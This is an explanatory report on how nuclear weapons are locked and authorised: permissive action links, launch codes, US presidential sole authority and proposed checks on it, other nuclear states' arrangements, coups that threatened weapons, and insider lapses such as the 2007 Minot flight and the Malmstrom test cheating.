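A lock adds a second party to the decision only if someone else has the code and can send it in time. After NSAM 160, Cotter and Smith went to Europe to help American officers devise a system for storing codes and releasing them on the president's authority.

Elliott notes that if one headquarters keeps all the codes, an enemy who destroys it or cuts its communications may make every locked weapon useless, but that if codes go further down the chain of command, more people can leak or misuse them. Cotter later described the same tension, and wrote that the designers of the American system gave high priority to ensuring that the codes would survive an attack. That suggests holding them in a fair number of places.

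Public evidence is consistent with this. According to Bellovin, PAL codes are "moderately widely distributed", with encrypted copies at air bases. An encrypted copy is a form of split knowledge, because the base holds a code it cannot read and someone else holds the key. Bellovin suggests that the message authorizing an attack might carry that key, so the order and the means of obeying it would arrive together. This is his inference, but such an arrangement would answer the officers' objection to Agnew's lock.

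Wiesner had made a similar point in 1962. He argued that any link that could carry the order to go should also be able to carry a lock's combination, and that without such a link there was no real control over the weapons anyway. Like Agnew's reply to the officers, his argument leaves out commanders with pre-delegated authority.

Officials must also decide how many weapons should share a code. If many weapons share one, a single short message can unlock them all, which helps when communications may be failing, but a single leak exposes the whole group. Separate codes limit the damage from a leak but require more messages and more record-keeping, and a crew that receives the wrong code cannot unlock its weapon.

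Rekeying, or changing the codes, deals with some of this by making old codes useless to anyone who copied them or has since left the job. It can also restore control after a false alarm, because headquarters can have the weapons relocked and change the codes it sent out. Cotter counted this ability to recall control among the strengths of the American scheme. But a president who knows that releasing the codes is reversible may be more willing to release them, so rekeying could either increase or reduce caution.

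### Bombers, missiles and ships

Long-range forces mostly use a different kind of lock. In its 1996 manual, the Department of Defense distinguished three systems. A PAL is part of the warhead. The Code Enable System requires a code before arming can begin for bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers and submarines. The Positive Enable System requires a code before anyone can launch a land-based intercontinental missile.

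The last two are coded switch systems, which the manual classes as features of the weapon system (the warhead together with the aircraft or missile that delivers it). They stop a crew from using weapons it has been given. A PAL also protects a warhead that is in storage, on a truck, or in the hands of someone who has no aircraft. This protection matters most where a weapon might change hands. A missile in an American silo sits under a heavy concrete lid, so the main concern is the crew, and a lock on the launch equipment addresses that.

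Some bombers have used both PALs in their weapons and a coded switch in the aircraft. When B-1 crews stood on nuclear alert, the PALs were unlocked before take-off because the crew could not operate them from the cockpit. The aircraft's switch then blocked the weapons' use until an authorization code arrived.

In August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on permissive links for the land-based missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. Coded switches eventually went into the silos, but former officers and the Air Force disagree about whether the codes were all zeros for years.

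The Navy resisted PALs the longest. They had been developed because of the risks of capture and foreign custody, but weapons on a ship at sea faced little risk of capture and had no foreign custodian. Communications were also an obstacle, especially with submarines, which might not receive a message carrying a code. The broadest option in Wiesner's memorandum had included bombs on carriers in European waters, but Navy weapons at sea went without PALs for decades. Some, such as nuclear depth charges, had locks that crews activated only when the weapons came ashore.

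According to Stevens, the Navy long insisted on its own method for some weapons, a removable component that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. The component is a physical form of the second party's consent, and it protects against a sailor who gets into the magazine but not against the commander. The Navy found even this method too slow for submarine-launched missiles. If Elliott's list is correct, the warhead for the Navy's sea-launched cruise missile had a CAT D lock by 2005.

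### A slow deployment

Kennedy's order planned for locks on all the NATO weapons by August 1964. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's explicit permission, an official version of Agnew's advice to the sentry.

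In 1974, twelve years after NSAM 160, an armed quarrel broke out between two NATO members. The secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons in the area had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, gave this account in a memoir published thirty years later, without naming the countries. Bellovin takes them to be Greece and Turkey, which is almost certainly right, since the two came close to war over Cyprus that summer. He adds that the army and air force of one of these countries "apparently" had a standoff over the American weapons, but he does not say which country.

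Full deployment is supposed to have followed within about two years, but whether it did depends on whether mechanical locks count as PALs. The 1975 US State Department document still lists mechanical combination locks for demolition charges, artillery shells and two kinds of short-range missile, Honest John and Nike Hercules. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had mechanical locks, according to a 1987 study by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver. Bellovin calls these locks "PALs" too, so every weapon may have had a lock by 1976, while many still had the type that Wiesner had called an interim measure.

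A lack of better technology does not explain the delay. After 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission assigned Sandia to develop Livermore's tamper-resistant design, and for a time this was one of Sandia's major projects. The work was unusual because, as Stevens recalls, nobody had defined the threats the device had to withstand or the right responses to them. Sandia completed the development by about the middle of the decade and shelved the design "to await a customer." The armed services were the only possible customer, and they were not asking for it.

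### The current American rules

No official public source lists which lock each American weapon has today. According to the 2020 edition of the Department of Defense's handbook, most modern PALs contain a switch that accepts multiple codes, which was the main innovation of CAT D.

The US Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires a combination of administrative, procedural and technical measures, so a coded lock is only one part of the protection, alongside measures such as guards and the two-person rule. The order's first stated purpose for these measures is to ensure authorized use when the proper authority directs it.

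The US Department of Energy and the Department of War, the current name for the Department of Defense, have to agree on the result. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), they share judgment and responsibility for safety, security and control. Disputes they cannot settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments.

These rules reflect the old argument between the laboratories and the armed services. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) calls for controls and design features that prevent deliberate unauthorized acts that could lead to a nuclear detonation. For weapons already delivered to the military, it also requires these measures to be consistent with the military's operational requirements.

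## Who must consent at the top, and what happened in coups

The president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Locks, codes and two-person teams restrain only the people between the president and the weapon.

### The president's order

The US Congressional Research Service describes what would happen if warning systems detected an attack. The president would join an emergency conference, where the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would explain the attack and the options. The president would then choose an option and prove his identity with codes from a card he carries. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), a duty officer in the Pentagon's command center checks the president's response, and the center then sends the order directly to the crews.

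The other people involved advise the president, check that the order is genuine or pass it on, but none of them has a formal veto. The secretary of defense does not have to agree, though many people believe otherwise, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. William Perry, who was secretary from 1994 to 1997, said in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that the president might not call the secretary at all, and could go ahead even if everyone in the room thought it a bad idea.

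Officers have to obey an order only if it is legal, which gives them some room to object. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

The president's sole authority began as a limit on the armed forces. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formally approved the plan to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who wrote the strike order, later described President Truman's part as "one of noninterference". On August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb could be dropped in about a week. The Army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman had made his own consent a second requirement for a decision the generals had been carrying forward without him. A National Security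 Council paper made presidential authorization formal policy in 1948.

At the time there was also a real two-party rule between governments. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against anyone else. Britain consented in July 1945, more or less as a formality, and the two governments had dropped the requirement by 1948.

The legal basis for the president's sole authority affects how it could be changed. The Congressional Research Service calls the authority inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also cites statutes, such as one that lets the president direct the transfer of weapons to the military. According to *The President and the Bomb*, the policy came from directives, and the constitutional argument appeared only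 later. If so, Congress may have more freedom to require a second person's consent, but the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* describes the question as unresolved.

The president's control may also weaken once a war starts. Blair and colleagues argue that a president who orders a limited strike has reasons to approve further strikes in advance, in case missiles fail or communications break down. Commanders could then order those strikes without asking again.

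### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. He later told Radiolab that he had been "very satisfied" with the checks on launch crews. Then his class discussed preemptive strikes, and he noticed that nobody had mentioned any check on the person who gives the order.

After class he asked the instructor, who told him to put the question in writing. Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to put blind faith in one man's judgment. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know. It withheld his promotion and took away his security clearance. After he had exhausted his appeals, it made him retire, and he became a truck driver.

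However, General Russell Dougherty, the commander of Strategic Air Command, said that Hering added a condition whenever he promised to turn his key, such as having to believe the order was legal or morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. Radiolab's historian had not seen the Air Force's side of the file, so it is hard to tell who was right, though Hering does promise obedience in the letter.

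Dougherty had reason to worry. If every launch officer judged every order, neither the president nor an enemy he was trying to deter could count on any of them to launch. But Hering wanted to know whether someone higher up had a veto, so that he could obey with a clear conscience. He had not asked for launch officers to have one. No one higher up had a veto, and Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the same period, later said that no one had come up with an answer to Hering's question, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

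### Two unofficial second consents

The question became practical a year later, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and facing impeachment over the Watergate scandal. He reportedly told visitors that he could leave the room, pick up a telephone and cause tens of millions of deaths within half an hour.

Nixon's secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, later said he had instructed the military that any White House order that had not come through him "was to be sent to me directly and not to be acted upon". The Pentagon's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* (OSD Historical Office), records this and also records that President Ford was stunned to learn Schlesinger himself had given the story to the press. Ford called such conduct by a secretary of defense "inexcusable".

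The historian Stanley Kutler doubted that Schlesinger had told commanders to hold back presidential orders. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story rests on Schlesinger's word. The known messages to commanders from those days were calls for vigilance or routine expressions of loyalty, and none contained such an instruction. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* gives the obvious reply, that nobody would write one down, and reports that most historians accept the story.

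Schlesinger probably did say something of the kind to General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Newspapers reported the story within weeks, so he did not invent it in old age. But the evidence for the nuclear part is weaker. The 1974 reports, as Time summarizes them, were mainly about Nixon or an aide ordering military units to block the constitutional process. Taylor quotes Brown as confirming Schlesinger's account, but Brown was talking about troop orders, which would have passed through a Pentagon command center anyway. A nuclear order would have left far less time to find the secretary of defense, and the duty officers would have had to choose within minutes between his instruction and the president's.

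After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, felt he needed to follow this precedent, according to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril*. The book, as quoted by Coffee or Die, calls this "pulling a Schlesinger". On January 8 Milley gathered the officers who run the command center, went over the launch procedure with them and had each confirm that Milley was to be involved. He also telephoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to say that the United States was not about to attack.

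In a September 2021 memorandum to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service describes, Milley wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. He said he would join a conference to authenticate the president's order and make sure that the president was fully informed. By this account, he had only reminded officers of a procedure that already included him.

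If that is all he did, he ensured that a senior witness would be on the line. But if the officers would have delayed an order until they could reach him, he had acquired a veto that the law did not give him. The officers themselves may not have known whether they would have waited. Freethought Blogs' *Checks on the president's ability to fire nuclear weapons* (2021) recounts that critics said he had undermined civilian control, and that some called for his resignation or dismissal.

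An unofficial second consent depends on a particular person being in a particular job. From outside, it can also look like the seizure of control it is supposed to prevent, because an ambitious general could tell the command center to wait for his word just as a conscientious one could.

The public also can't easily tell whether such a check has operated. In April 2026, during the US war with Iran, Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, passed on a report that the current chairman, General Dan Caine, had refused President Trump the nuclear codes. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that Johnson wrote the next day that he had no confirmation of it. IBTimes UK's *White House Denies Claim Trump Sought Access To Nuclear Codes* (2026) reports that the White House denied that anything of the kind had happened. Johnson had described Caine as invoking a "privilege" of his office, but the chairman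 has no such privilege.

### Should a second person have to agree?

The usual argument for sole authority is speed. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness". Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing time to detect the attack and send out the order. Perry put it at six or seven.

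Much of this pressure comes from the land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Air Force planned from the late 1950s for missiles it could launch within minutes, and Minuteman was one such missile. Because the missiles sit in fixed silos, an enemy can target them, and a president who waits to launch them may lose them. A president can wait to use submarines at sea and bombers in the air. Perry therefore wanted to phase out the land-based missiles to give a president time to consult and to find out whether a warning was false.

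A president considering a nuclear first strike would have time to get a second party's consent, because the United States would be choosing when to strike. Members of Congress who want to change the system generally accept that a president under nuclear attack could not wait for Congress, and most of their bills concern first use.

The bills before Congress differ in how much consent they require:

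- The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) would forbid spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike.
- A House bill would require the secretary of defense to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal, according to Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025).
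- Another House bill, H.R. 8902, would require the secretary only to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

None of them has become law.

The Senate bill would create the strongest check, because a president cannot dismiss Congress. It would also involve two officials in retaliation, since a strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. The bill does not specify whether missiles still in flight would count. If they do not, a president who wanted to launch before they landed would need Congress's permission and could not get it in time.

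A president could satisfy the certification bill more quickly but also get around it more easily, since presidents choose their secretaries of defense and can replace them. In October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and the next official in line dismissed him the same evening. Even so, a president who has to work through several officials loses time and secrecy, and each official who refuses warns the next.

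The harder objection is that a bill like the Senate's could weaken deterrence. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, told Radiolab that she likes checks and balances, but that such a bill would signal to a potential adversary that "now there's doubt". The doubt would be about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons first, for example to save an ally that was losing a conventional war, which it has never ruled out. The bill's sponsors mean to leave retaliation for a nuclear attack alone. People who think the threat of first use keeps allies safe have a reason to oppose the bill, but others may be glad to see the threat weakened because they think carrying it out would be a catastrophe.

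Both sides also appeal to legitimacy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Ted Lieu, who wrote the House version of the Senate bill, told Radiolab that humanity's fate "should not rest on one person". He first introduced the bill before the 2016 election, when he expected Hillary Clinton to win. But the president is elected, and the secretary of defense and the generals are not. Giving a general the veto would partly reverse what Truman did in 1945. Giving it to the secretary is less troubling, because he is a Senate-confirmed civilian and because the power to block a strike is much less dangerous than the power to order one.

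In July 2025, a group including 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts went further than the bills, according to UChicago News. Their declaration, *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks every nuclear-armed state to adopt a two-person rule for "any decision" about using nuclear weapons, including retaliation. They also demand human control over AI in nuclear command, and they want the two-person rule alongside it because people are fallible too.

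The declaration calls only for two people to be "involved", which the American emergency conference arguably achieves already. If the signatories meant that both must consent, the requirement might add little delay, because the secretary of defense is supposed to be on the call. But if the secretary were dead or out of reach, the government would need a line of succession for the second person as well as for the president, and the officer taking the call would have to know who was next in both.

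The Iran war has made the argument less abstract. In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott (2026) appealed to officials as well as legislators in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by November more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

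### Other nuclear states

In Britain only the prime minister can authorize a nuclear strike. Officers authenticate the order and pass it on, much as in the United States. Former officials have suggested that the chief of the defence staff could refuse an order that seemed deranged, but the government has published no rule to that effect.

British missile submarines can launch without a code from shore, so they guard against an unauthorized launch by requiring several officers aboard to cooperate. The Royal Navy resisted locks for much the same reason as American officers did, arguing that it would be insulting to suggest that senior officers might disobey. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter to every submarine's commander, to be opened if the British state has been destroyed. Any consent in the letter would have been given months or years earlier.

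The French president also decides alone. France keeps a separate chain of control over the weapons, including a special unit of gendarmes, so that the forces that would deliver them do not have sole charge of them. This protects the president's authority against the armed forces but does not limit the president.

Russia's published doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase, a communications terminal for authorizing a launch. Some specialists believe the president needs at least one of the others to send a valid order. Others think the extra briefcases are for consultation, or are backups in case the president is killed. Outsiders do not know which view is right, and the answer could be different in peacetime and under attack.

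The three Asian powers assign the decision to committees, at least on paper. India announced in January 2003 that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister could authorize nuclear use, and that a second council, under the national security adviser, would carry out its orders. India has not said whether the prime minister needs the other members' votes. For years it also had physical two-party control, because civilian scientists kept the warheads and the armed forces kept the missiles. That separation is probably disappearing, because a submarine on patrol has to carry missiles with their warheads attached.

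Pakistan's National Command Authority includes ministers and military chiefs, and the prime minister chairs it. Officials have said that it decides by consensus or majority and that two or three people must supply codes before anyone can use a weapon. Nobody outside the country has been able to check this. Most observers think the army actually decides. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 strengthened the army's position by creating the post of commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the military chief's recommendation.

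In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, holds the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It is unknown whether Xi could order a launch without the other members. Three of them, including a vice-chairman, lost their posts between 2023 and 2025, so those who remain have reason to be careful about refusing him. China long kept most of its warheads in central storage away from the missiles, so many people had to cooperate before a launch. It now appears to keep part of its force ready to fire on warning of an attack, which removes some of that protection.

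### Algiers, April 1961

Authentication cannot settle which orders are legitimate during a coup. The officers who guard or operate the weapons may receive orders from two groups that each claim to be the government, and one group may have captured the other's codes.

On the night of April 21, 1961, four retired French generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. At Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, scientists and soldiers were preparing a nuclear device for France's fourth test. The device was experimental rather than a finished weapon, but the rebels might still have used it to bargain.

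Challe reportedly telephoned General Jean Thiry, the commander at the test site, and asked him to keep his "little bomb" for the rebels instead of setting it off. Thiry did not comply, and the test took place on April 25 on orders from Paris. The coup collapsed that night.

The explosion was much weaker than expected, which encouraged the theory that de Gaulle had the device detonated in a hurry to keep it from the rebels. This is plausible, since detonating it would ensure they couldn't take it. But the test was already due around then, and an experimental device can underperform for ordinary technical reasons. The test may also have been planned for that week, and the coup may have made the French government less willing to postpone it.

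In either case, no lock protected the device. The rebels did not get it because Thiry would not cooperate with Challe and Paris could still reach him. The wider coup failed in a similar way. De Gaulle appealed to the army by radio on April 23, and large numbers of conscripts, listening on transistor sets, refused to follow their officers.

### Moscow, August 1991

The 1991 Soviet coup is the closest that plotters have come to holding a superpower's launch system. On August 18, plotters including the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house in Crimea. The officers who carried his nuclear briefcase also lost their connection, and they took the briefcase back to Moscow the next day.

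Yazov had the second briefcase. The third belonged to Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. Moiseyev worked under Yazov and did not openly oppose the coup, although how far he supported it is still disputed. By most accounts, the defense ministry controlled all three briefcases for about two days.

Two of the three holders belonged to the same ministry, and the third relied on communications that the plotters could cut, so the arrangement was weaker than it looked. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

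The briefcases may not have been enough for the plotters to launch a nuclear strike. They transmitted permission to the General Staff, but other people still had to turn it into orders for the missile forces, submarines and bombers. According to several later accounts, the commanders of those forces, Yuri Maksimov, Vladimir Chernavin and Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, agreed among themselves not to carry out a nuclear order from the plotters. Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force, also urged Yazov to withdraw his troops from Moscow. As on the submarine B-59 in 1962, the remaining protection depended on particular officers being willing to refuse.

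The coup collapsed on August 21 without testing whether they would have kept to it. The plotters wanted to prevent a treaty that would have decentralized the Soviet Union, and there is no sign that they thought of using nuclear weapons.

### Incirlik, July 2016

On July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Incirlik, a Turkish air base that American forces share, reportedly held about fifty American B61 bombs in underground vaults. Tanker aircraft from the base refueled the plotters' fighters, and the authorities arrested the Turkish base commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, after the coup failed. They also temporarily closed the base's airspace and cut its outside power for about a week, so the Americans ran on generators.

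There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs. An intruder would have had to get past American guards, into the vaults and then past the bombs' permissive action links. Unlike the safeguards of 1961 and 1991, these did not depend on which side local officers took. The guards, a procedural safeguard, answered to the US government, and the Turkish plotters could not get the codes for the locks, which were a technical safeguard. Agnew had wanted this kind of protection when he saw allied aircraft loaded with bombs that had no locks.

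But the coup was over by the next day, so it did not show how long the arrangement would have held. In August 2016, a Stimson Center report called the question of whether the United States could have kept control of the bombs through a long civil conflict in Turkey unanswerable. A lock can prevent the use of a captured bomb, perhaps for a long time, but it cannot get the bomb back. A faction that surrounded the base could have used the bombs as bargaining leverage without learning a code, as Challe may have hoped to do with the device at Reggane.

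## What the record shows about insiders

As far as the public record shows, nobody has ever launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authorization. Elise Rowan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative surveyed the known near misses in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015). She found that several involved accidents or false warnings of attack, but none involved an unauthorized launch.

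### The limits of a clean record

The record is weaker evidence for the safeguards than it looks, because the number of serious attempts is unknown. A government would probably keep a failed attempt secret, and it might never hear about someone who considered an attempt and gave up. If nobody has tried, the record cannot show whether the safeguards would stop an attempt, though they may have discouraged people from trying.

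Suppose instead that insiders have made *n* attempts, that all of them failed, and that each had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. The probability of seeing no successes is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this probability down to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Even ten failures in a row would exclude only success rates above about 26%. Three would exclude only rates above 63%, and it would take a hundred to bring the limit down to 3%.

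Counting years avoids guessing the number of attempts. The nuclear age has lasted 81 years without an unauthorized launch or detonation, which by the same formula excludes a risk above about 3.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in the next twenty years would be slightly more than half. The real risk may be far lower, but the clean record alone can't show that.

Experts who know the system disagree about how safe it is. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who thought the chance of an unauthorized missile launch was "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". She also cites two former secretaries of defense, Robert McNamara and William Perry, who thought luck had helped the world avoid nuclear war. Engineers often estimate the chance of rare failures by combining the failure rates of a system's parts, but this works poorly when the threat is a person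 acting deliberately. According to Rowan, the US National Academies advised against relying on such estimates to improve security at the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants.

The record since 1945 also includes no nuclear war. After a first limited strike, crews might already hold the codes for further strikes. Replacing those codes would often take a full day at a missile base, according to Blair and colleagues, and days or weeks for submarines that had to return to port.

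The history of how the safeguards worked on ordinary days is more informative.

### A commander and a row of zeros

General Thomas Power ran the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, from 1957 to 1964. In 1959 he finished a book that advocated striking the Soviet Union first under certain conditions. The Defense Department suppressed it, according to Time's *The Man Who Differed*. Horace Wade, a general who had served under him, later said he used to worry that Power was "not stable" and controlled so many weapons.

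Power argued with his superiors, but he is not known to have attempted an unauthorized attack. For much of his tenure, however, the bombers and missiles had no coded locks that depended on anyone outside his command. If he had given a false order, the main obstacle would have been subordinates who recognized it as false and refused.

Coded switches on the Minuteman missiles were supposed to add a technical obstacle to unauthorized launch. McNamara, secretary of defense when the missiles entered service, believed he had personally made sure they did. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes telling him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

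According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command set the locks to eight zeros. Crews following the launch checklist had to check that nobody had dialed in any other digit. He thought the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than that the locks might interfere with a valid order.

Ten years later, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true. The military answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

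Blair (2015) replied with documents. An unclassified technical manual from June 1973 gives 00000000 as the setting of the code switches "under normal conditions", and he found no step in its launch checklist for entering anything else. The command's own history for 1977, since declassified, is stronger evidence. It describes a program to remove the enabling code from the launch control centers and install new panels that would work only with a code sent in the launch order, so the crews must have had the enabling code in the centers before then.

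The dispute may have been partly about wording. The 1973 manual mentions a "secure code" that the equipment supplied when a crew member turned a switch. If the zeros were only the panel's setting and the real code was stored behind it, the military's denial could be literally true. Even so, Blair was right about the point that mattered, because the crew would have had everything it needed to enable the missiles without outside consent.

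Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused permissive action links (PALs) with the systems that control launch equipment. The all-zero code is therefore not evidence about the PAL codes for the bombs in Europe.

*When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) explains that the switches were meant to restrain launch crews and that senior officers had access to the codes. That purpose was narrower than McNamara's confidence in the switches suggests. Even with a secret code, they would have done little to restrain a commander like Power.

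Before 1977, the protection against a rogue crew was the two-person rule and the need for a second launch vote. Blair writes that crews routinely slept on duty, in violation of the rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. The reason for the 1977 change was partly financial. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crew members, who would work longer hours and be allowed to nap, so it needed a technical safeguard for when only one officer was awake. Bellovin partly credits an article Blair co-wrote that year about terrorists seizing missile silos. Both explanations may be right, but the command's history supports the one about staffing.

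### Four checks and one mistaken belief

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads under one wing from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without anyone involved knowing they were there.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how a bomber came to carry nuclear warheads by mistake. The bomber was supposed to carry two racks of six cruise missiles, all with their warheads removed. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the racks with another. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that the crews worked from, so the crews collected a rack that still had its warheads.

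The team that opened the storage building was supposed to check every missile in it but did not do so properly. Three other groups, ending with the aircrew, were then supposed to make their own checks, and none followed the procedure. A crew at Barksdale did follow it and found the warheads about a day and a half after they had left storage.

Everyone at Minot started from the same false belief that the missiles were harmless, so the checks were not independent. This was a common-cause failure. Four independent checks that each miss one mistake in ten will together miss one in ten thousand, but Rowan warns that, in general, multiplying the probabilities of linked failures makes a system look safer than it is. The shared belief also disabled other protections, because special guards and rules for nuclear weapons are of little use while everyone thinks the weapon is a dummy.

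The procedures had been weakening for years. Checking the storage building properly took about 45 minutes, so crews had begun hooking up the trailer while the check was still under way. Some crews did not think "verify" required a visual check. Missiles without warheads, once marked with placards and orange cones, were now marked with a sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signature and serial numbers whenever bomber weapons changed hands, though it still required them for the warheads of land-based missiles.

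Inspectors had missed all of this. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the inquiry, told senators that the scope of the inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected similar failures from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and other guarded organizations. They found that people bend security rules when the rules compete with deadlines, convenience or good relations with colleagues. Tests do not necessarily reveal this behavior. At Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium, managers of the guard company told the guards in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target, and the company received $2.2 million in bonuses for its results.

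Nobody at Minot was trying to steal or arm a weapon, so the flight did not test the safeguards against a malicious insider. Blair's list of nearly 1,500 reported incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013 has the same limitation. It includes broken equipment and security lapses as well as some intentional violations of safety rules, and a high count may partly reflect honest reporting.

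### What colleagues do not report

In 2013, agents investigating several Air Force officers for drugs searched the phones of three who worked at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana. They found answers to the monthly tests that launch officers must pass. By March 2014, the investigation had grown to 100 officers, according to a Defense Department briefing (2014), and the allegations against nine of them had not held up. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014).

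The main inquiry substantiated 79 cases. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 28 officers had both sent and received answers and another 30 had received them. Sixteen had sent answers or asked for them. The other five had taken no part but had known about the cheating and kept quiet.

General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the bomber and missile forces, said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders sometimes used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they had to get everything right. The investigators blamed leaders for "tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might otherwise fall short, according to the Observer-Reporter. The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership posts at the base, and the wing commander resigned.

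The two-person rule relies on people who will stop a colleague and report him. At Malmstrom, dozens of screened officers kept cheating on a test secret from their superiors, and some of the messages were two years old when the agents found them by chance. This doesn't show that the same officers would have covered for someone trying to launch a missile, because sharing answers to a test that everyone would pass anyway is easy to excuse as helping a friend. But the reliability program depends on reports of fairly small things, such as drinking or odd behavior, which are also easy to excuse.

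Wilson told reporters that there was no evidence of cheating at the other missile bases. The Air Force had reached this conclusion partly by asking every crew member to disclose anything that might disqualify them. This works only if people are willing to report themselves, and the officers at Malmstrom had not been.

Some insiders show clear warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 percent of the cases, supervisors or colleagues had already noticed worrying behavior. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants before his arrest in Yemen in 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. He had told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it.

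### Removals under the reliability program

The screening program for nuclear personnel produces some of the few numbers available. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, obtained the annual totals for 1975 to 1990. These are some of them:

| Year | People in the program | Removed during the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
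| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period the armed services removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the removals and alcohol for 11 percent. Most of the rest were for mental, physical or character traits, courts-martial and other serious misconduct, or a poor attitude. Abrams attributed the fall in the 1980s mainly to the introduction of drug testing in 1981 and a policy of zero tolerance.

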